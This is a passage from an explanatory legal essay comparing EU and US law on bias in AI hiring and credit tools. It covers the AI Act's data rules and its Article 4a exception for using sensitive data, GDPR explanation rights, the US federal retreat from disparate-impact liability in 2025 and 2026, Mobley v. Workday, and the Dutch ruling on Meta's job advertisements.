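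For a hiring tool, the labels are usually past hiring decisions, so a provider could satisfy the rule on representative data with equal numbers of women and men and still train the model to repeat past prejudice. The provider should find this problem when it carries out its duty to examine the data for bias, if it looks at the labels. The experiment can't show how much label bias real hiring records contain. Its test data were also samples of the original datasets, so any prejudice already in their labels was treated as correct.

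Ceccon and colleagues propose that developers publish a "data bias profile" with a measure for each type of bias. The simplest measure is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. For label bias, they train a model and check whether it separates favourable from unfavourable cases less well in one group than in the other. They present the profile as a proof of concept, and it has no legal status.

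A European standard is supposed to settle such methods. Authorities presume that a provider that follows a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in 2023 and renewed the request in 2025. The delay in producing them became a main reason for the Omnibus. In November 2026, *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) still described the choice of metric as a matter for providers, standardisation and the interpretation of non-discrimination law.

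### Using sensitive data to find bias

Comparing groups requires personal data about their members. Data on sex and age are the easiest to use because the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, treats them as ordinary personal data. Data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation belong to the GDPR's special categories, which companies generally may not use without a specific exception.

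*De spanning tussen het non-discriminatierecht en het gegevensbeschermingsrecht* (Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) illustrates the problem with an employer whose AI system picks the 50 best applications from thousands. Half of the applicants have an immigrant background, but everyone selected appears to be a white Dutch person. The employer ought to investigate, but it does not know the applicants' ethnic origin, and the GDPR generally forbids it to ask for this information or infer it from other data. Consent is one exception, but organisations often can't obtain valid consent.

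The 2024 Act therefore contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems in Article 10(5). The Omnibus deleted it and put a broader one, Article 4a, in its place. A provider may use special categories of data as far as this is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias under Article 10, on six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The provider limits re-use of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
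- It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have worked.

The second paragraph of Article 4a also lets deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, use such data on the same conditions. They may use it only to look for biases likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The paragraph expressly does not require them to look for these biases. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can prepare for 2027.

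A Dutch case shows why the extension matters. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that the dating app Breeze was able and required to adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. But *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) points out that dating apps are not high-risk, so Article 10(5) did not allow Breeze to use the data it needed. Article 4a can now allow such use.

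The European Commission had proposed allowing the processing where it was "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate" for the additional companies. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council restored "strictly necessary" for everyone. The Court of Justice uses this phrase for a demanding test in its data protection case law. Van Bekkum concludes that a provider must define precisely which bias it is looking for and choose the least intrusive way to find it, for example by testing a sample instead of the whole dataset.

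EDRi still objects to the result, warning that the exception could make sensitive data a normal part of AI development and that pseudonymisation gives weak protection because AI tools can re-identify people. It also sees a gap in oversight, since most of the Act's other requirements do not apply to systems that are not high-risk. This last objection is the strongest, because a company may now hold data on its customers' religion or health for testing without having to show an AI regulator that it tested anything. Data protection authorities can still intervene. But if the ban returned, Breeze or the Dutch employer could not lawfully check a suspicion of bias.

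The fourth condition may cause trouble in practice. An employer that collects data on its applicants' ethnic origin to test a tool for bias apparently cannot pass the data to the company that built the tool, although that company understands the model best.

### One CV-ranking tool under two laws

Suppose a provider trains a CV-ranking tool on applications from many companies, with women and men equally represented. The provider discovers that employers used to reject people with career breaks, so it corrects the labels and records what it did. It then tests the tool by selecting the top half of a set of applicants, and the tool selects women and men at the same rate. The provider has a good case that it complies with Article 10.

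An employer buys the tool for a vacancy that attracts 200 women and 200 men. It has time to interview only 40 people, so it takes the top tenth of the ranking, which contains 14 women and 26 men. This means 7% of the women and 13% of the men get an interview. The tool gives a small bonus for long, uninterrupted experience in one post, which made no difference in the middle of the ranking but determines who reaches the top.

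A rejected woman who obtained these figures could probably establish a prima facie case of indirect sex discrimination against the employer. The employer would then have to justify the ranking. The provider's compliance with Article 10 would not be enough, because compliance does not show that the bonus helps to identify better workers. The provider's records might help the claimant if they showed that another version performed equally well without the bonus.

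A regulator could argue that the provider should also have tested smaller selections, because Article 10(4) requires it to consider how customers will use the tool. But a provider cannot foresee every vacancy and cut-off. Meding similarly argues that providers may not know the context in which a deployer will use their system, so their tests alone may not be enough.

Conversely, a provider that never examined its data breaches Article 10 even if its tool happens to treat everyone equally and so does not breach non-discrimination law. An authority can fine the provider without finding a victim.

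### Systems already on the market

The sixteen-month delay also means that more systems may never have to meet the requirements. Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market or in service on 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

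The European Commission explained in its proposal that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones. A provider could therefore launch its CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and offer the same version to private employers for years without examining the data under Article 10. EDRi criticises this as an incentive to bring systems to market early. The need to update hiring tools limits the incentive, but it is uncertain whether retraining a model on newer CVs counts as a significant change of design.

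Others think the Omnibus did too little for companies. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they only gave the EU more time.

### What a rejected applicant can find out

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects them and that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The rejected woman could ask the employer what role the tool played and what the main elements of the decision were. The Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, though not Article 86 itself, so she probably cannot rely on the article before December 2027. If the tool was already on the market by then, Article 111(2) may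 rule out her request even after that date.

The GDPR already offers a second route. In Dun and Bradstreet Austria (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. As Grazioso and colleagues summarise the ruling, the Court of Justice held that such customers can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complicated formula is not enough. The explanation must let them contest the decision. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests.

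This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In the example, the ranking was in effect the decision for 360 applicants, because the recruiter read only the top 40 CVs. The employer might reply that the recruiter chose whom to hire. However, in SCHUFA (2023) the Court had already treated a credit score as an automated decision where a lender draws heavily on it, and the same reasoning could apply to the ranking.

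Either explanation might reveal that a career break lowered the woman's position, but it would not include the success rates of 7% and 13%, because both rights cover only the applicant's own case. Under Article 77, a public equality body can go through the market surveillance authority to request the documentation that the Act requires, including the provider's bias tests. Those tests would show equal results for the top half of the provider's own test group. The Act does not generally require the employer to calculate the success rates for its 400 applicants.

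## 2025 and 2026: the US federal government abandons disparate impact while Europe keeps its rule

Since 1978, US federal guidelines, unlike the AI Act, have called for employers to record applicants' sex, race and ethnicity and to compare how often each group succeeds. The guidelines rest on disparate impact, the US counterpart of indirect discrimination. The federal government began to abandon disparate impact in April 2025.

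### How an American claim works

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In Griggs v. Duke Power (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban covers effects as well as motives, an idea European lawmakers later borrowed. The company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more black applicants than white ones, and neither had much to do with performing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company.

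The Court made such claims harder in Wards Cove (1989), a case about an Alaskan salmon cannery where most of the cannery workers were nonwhite and most of the other staff were white. It required workers to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity, and to persuade the court that the practice had no business justification. Congress reversed the second requirement in 1991, when it wrote disparate impact into Title VII. Even a Justice Department opinion that is hostile to the doctrine, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), describes the resulting claim in three steps:

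1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Under the 1991 statute, a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if the worker shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis, which matters for complex models.

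For the first step, the 1978 guidelines provide a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate. The six Berkeley departments discussed earlier admitted 30.4% of women and 44.5% of men, so the women's rate was 68% of the men's and fails the test. (Title VII does not cover university admissions, so this example only illustrates the arithmetic.) The rule does not account for the gap mostly disappearing within departments. In a real claim, that would matter when the claimant had to name the practice responsible.

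The four-fifths rule can also miss a disparity. The ratio in Seymour-Smith was 0.89, above the 0.8 threshold, but a majority in the House of Lords thought the gap considerable. A tool that rejected 2% of men and 20% of women would also pass, with a ratio of 0.82, even though it rejected women ten times as often. American courts treat the rule as a rough guide and often prefer tests of statistical significance.

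EU law has no such number. It also requires the employer to explain why a less harmful rule would not do, whereas in the United States the worker has to find an alternative and prove that it works. This is very difficult for a rejected applicant who has no access to the model.

### The federal retreat

President Trump signed the executive order "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy" on 23 April 2025. The order set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. According to Holland & Knight's *Executive Order* (2025), it also revoked earlier presidents' approval of Justice Department rules under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that covers organisations receiving federal money.

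The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff in September 2025 to close complaints that rested on disparate impact alone. Workers could still take those complaints to court themselves.

The Justice Department published the repeal of its Title VI disparate-impact rules on 10 December 2025, on the ground that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination. This change left claimants with the fewest alternatives. The Supreme Court had decided in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce such rules, so once the department repealed them, nobody else could enforce them.

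The change reached credit law in 2026. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate, and Regulation B sets out how it applies. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the regulation had referred to an "effects test" since 1977. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed removing that reference in November 2025. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the proposal unchanged, effective 21 July 2026. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the effects test.

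Under the new rule, lenders will face claims only where emails or other documents show intentional bias, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule*. That leaves little room for a claim against a credit model that has learned proxies from old loan decisions, because such a model can produce biased results without anyone intending them or writing about them.

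Opponents have sued at least twice. Two non-profits and two fair-lending consultancies sued in federal court in Washington on 27 May 2026, arguing that the CFPB had exceeded its authority and acted arbitrarily (Orrick, *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. These plaintiffs also object to a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and to new limits on lending programmes for disadvantaged groups (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

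The EEOC's chair had asked the Justice Department whether the agency's reading of Title VII was constitutional, and the department's Office of Legal Counsel answered on 9 June 2026 that it was not. Its opinion keeps disparate impact as a way to uncover hidden intent, but makes claims much harder to win. An employer would only have to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The worker would have to prove that this practice, and not some outside factor, caused the gap.

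Under this reading, the employer with the CV-ranking tool could defend its bonus for long, uninterrupted experience by saying that such experience is plausibly useful, whereas the Bilka test would require it to show that the bonus is appropriate and necessary. The opinion is also hard to reconcile with the 1991 statute, because it presumes that employers' requirements are job related, while the statute requires employers to demonstrate it.

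In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, announced that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims in any context. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* describes the four-fifths rule as suspect and criticises a common technique for inferring people's race from their surname and address, which critics say has high error rates for minorities. This criticism has some merit, but investigators use the technique because they often have no data on borrowers' race. European companies have a similar shortage of data, which Article 4a of the AI Act is meant to relieve.

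The federal government has been slower to drop the 1978 selection guidelines. In July 2026 its personnel office, OPM, removed references to them from its own hiring rules. The EEOC also moved to end the annual reports on workforce demographics that large employers file (ABC News, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026).

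The EEOC has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the selection guidelines themselves, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The guidelines stay in place until a final rule removes them. Two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion, the White House office that reviews regulations had extended the guidelines' record-keeping duty to June 2029. DirectEmployers (2026) therefore advised federal contractors to keep collecting data on applicants' race, ethnicity and sex.

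### What workers and borrowers can still use

Title VII itself has not changed. The Justice Department's opinion binds the EEOC but not the courts, and workers can still sue for disparate impact (Zheliabovskii, 2026, *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*). Courts do not have to accept the CFPB's reading of the credit statute either. Since the Supreme Court's Loper Bright decision in 2024, they interpret statutes without deferring to agencies.

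The best-known private case about AI in hiring is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's software and every employer turned him down. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. The federal court in Northern California let his disparate-impact claims proceed in 2024, on the theory that a company screening applicants for employers may be acting as their agent. The EEOC had supported Mobley, and according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the agency relied on guidance about algorithms that it later deleted. In May 2025 the court allowed him to notify other applicants across the country, who could then join the age claim.

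Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts had taken that view, but the judge refused to dismiss the age claims. Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the order of 6 March 2026 changed little. The court ruled on another motion to dismiss in June, and Duane Morris stresses that this ruling did not decide the merits.

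Mobley has two advantages over a European applicant. He can sue the company that built the tool, whereas the rejected woman in the CV-ranking example would normally sue the employer. American procedure also lets him demand evidence from Workday before trial, a right the Court of Justice refused Ms Meister. But he had to suspect discrimination first, and the case has already taken more than three years. The EEOC can open an investigation without a victim's complaint, so its withdrawal most harms people who don't suspect they were discriminated against.

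Some states still have their own disparate impact laws, including California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York, according to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Since January 2026, Illinois has also forbidden employers to use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, or to use postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics. New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The auditor calculates the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, but the city sets no pass mark.

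Colorado's 2024 AI law was closer to the EU's approach. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful disparate impact. In 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start to the end of June 2026, and legislators kept debating a rewrite. President Trump criticised the law in a December 2025 executive order, saying it might force AI models to produce false results.

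### Does liability for effects make employers count by race?

The administration argues that employers will take race into account to avoid any racial gap in their results that they may have to defend. The Office of Legal Counsel's main example is Ricci v. DeStefano (2009). New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and the successful candidates lost their chance of promotion. The Supreme Court held that this was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city had no strong basis for expecting to lose such a claim.

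The FTC adds that almost every requirement affects some group more than another. It cites the law professor Gail Heriot, who promised $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could show her a job qualification that had made a difference in a real case and had no disparate impact on any group, and who has not had to pay. In theory employers can defend a requirement as a business necessity, but the FTC cites the lawyer Alison Somin, who writes that many cautious employers act as though that defence gave them no real protection.

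Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, defends the doctrine in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She replies that the law forbids only unjustified disparities, so an employer may keep a job-related test with unequal results if there is no less discriminatory alternative. In one of her examples, a trucking company rejected women drivers because of a test, without evidence that the test related to the job. Many of the women had already done such work successfully. She argues that the law gives employers a reason to check that an AI tool predicts job performance.

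The Justice Department also relies on Louisiana v. Callais (2026), a Supreme Court decision on voting rights. Burrows answers that Callais concerned the deliberate use of race to draw an electoral district, whereas Title VII's disparate-impact rule protects workers of every race. The FTC considers it unsettled whether white people can bring disparate-impact claims based on race, or men can bring them based on sex. If they could not, the constitutional objection would be stronger.

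Ricci supports both sides. Fear of liability led the city to make a decision based on race, but the firefighters won under Title VII, so the statute already had a remedy for the overreaction. The 1991 Act also forbids employers to adjust test scores or set different cut-offs by race or sex. A few court cases cannot show how often employers secretly balance their workforce anyway.

It is less clear whether an employer may change a tool for everybody to narrow a gap. In Burrows's view, the law should encourage employers to drop irrelevant criteria. But the Office of Legal Counsel writes that even neutral measures are intentional discrimination if their purpose is to alter the racial balance. That is difficult to reconcile with the third step of a claim, where employers are expected to adopt an equally effective alternative because it has less disparate impact. If courts accepted the Office's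 argument, a provider that retrained its model to narrow a racial gap could face legal risk in the United States for something that Article 10 may require in the EU.

### The Dutch decision on Meta

On 18 February 2025, two months before the executive order, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights applied the European rule to Facebook's job advertisements. The Clara Wichmann Foundation, which campaigns for women's rights, brought the case with the research organisation Global Witness. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the institute found that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated on grounds of sex.

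Even when an advertiser leaves the audience open to both sexes, Facebook's algorithm selects which users see the advertisement. The institute found that the algorithm showed advertisements for "typically female professions" mainly to women and so reinforced stereotypes (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). It said Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm.

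A woman who never sees an advertisement for a mechanic's job does not know that she missed it. Global Witness could get evidence without a rejected applicant coming forward, because it placed advertisements itself and looked at the breakdown by sex that Facebook gives to advertisers. This method would not work for a CV-ranking tool whose results only the employer can see.

The institute's decisions are not legally binding and it cannot fine anyone, though a Dutch court may take its decision on Meta into account. The US Justice Department had obtained more from Meta in 2022, when it sued over the delivery of housing advertisements, partly on a disparate-impact theory. Meta settled and agreed to build, under court supervision, a system that narrowed the gaps in delivery. The department now rejects the disparate-impact theory. In the EU, the AI Act's duty to examine job-advertising systems like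 Meta's for bias starts only in December 2027.
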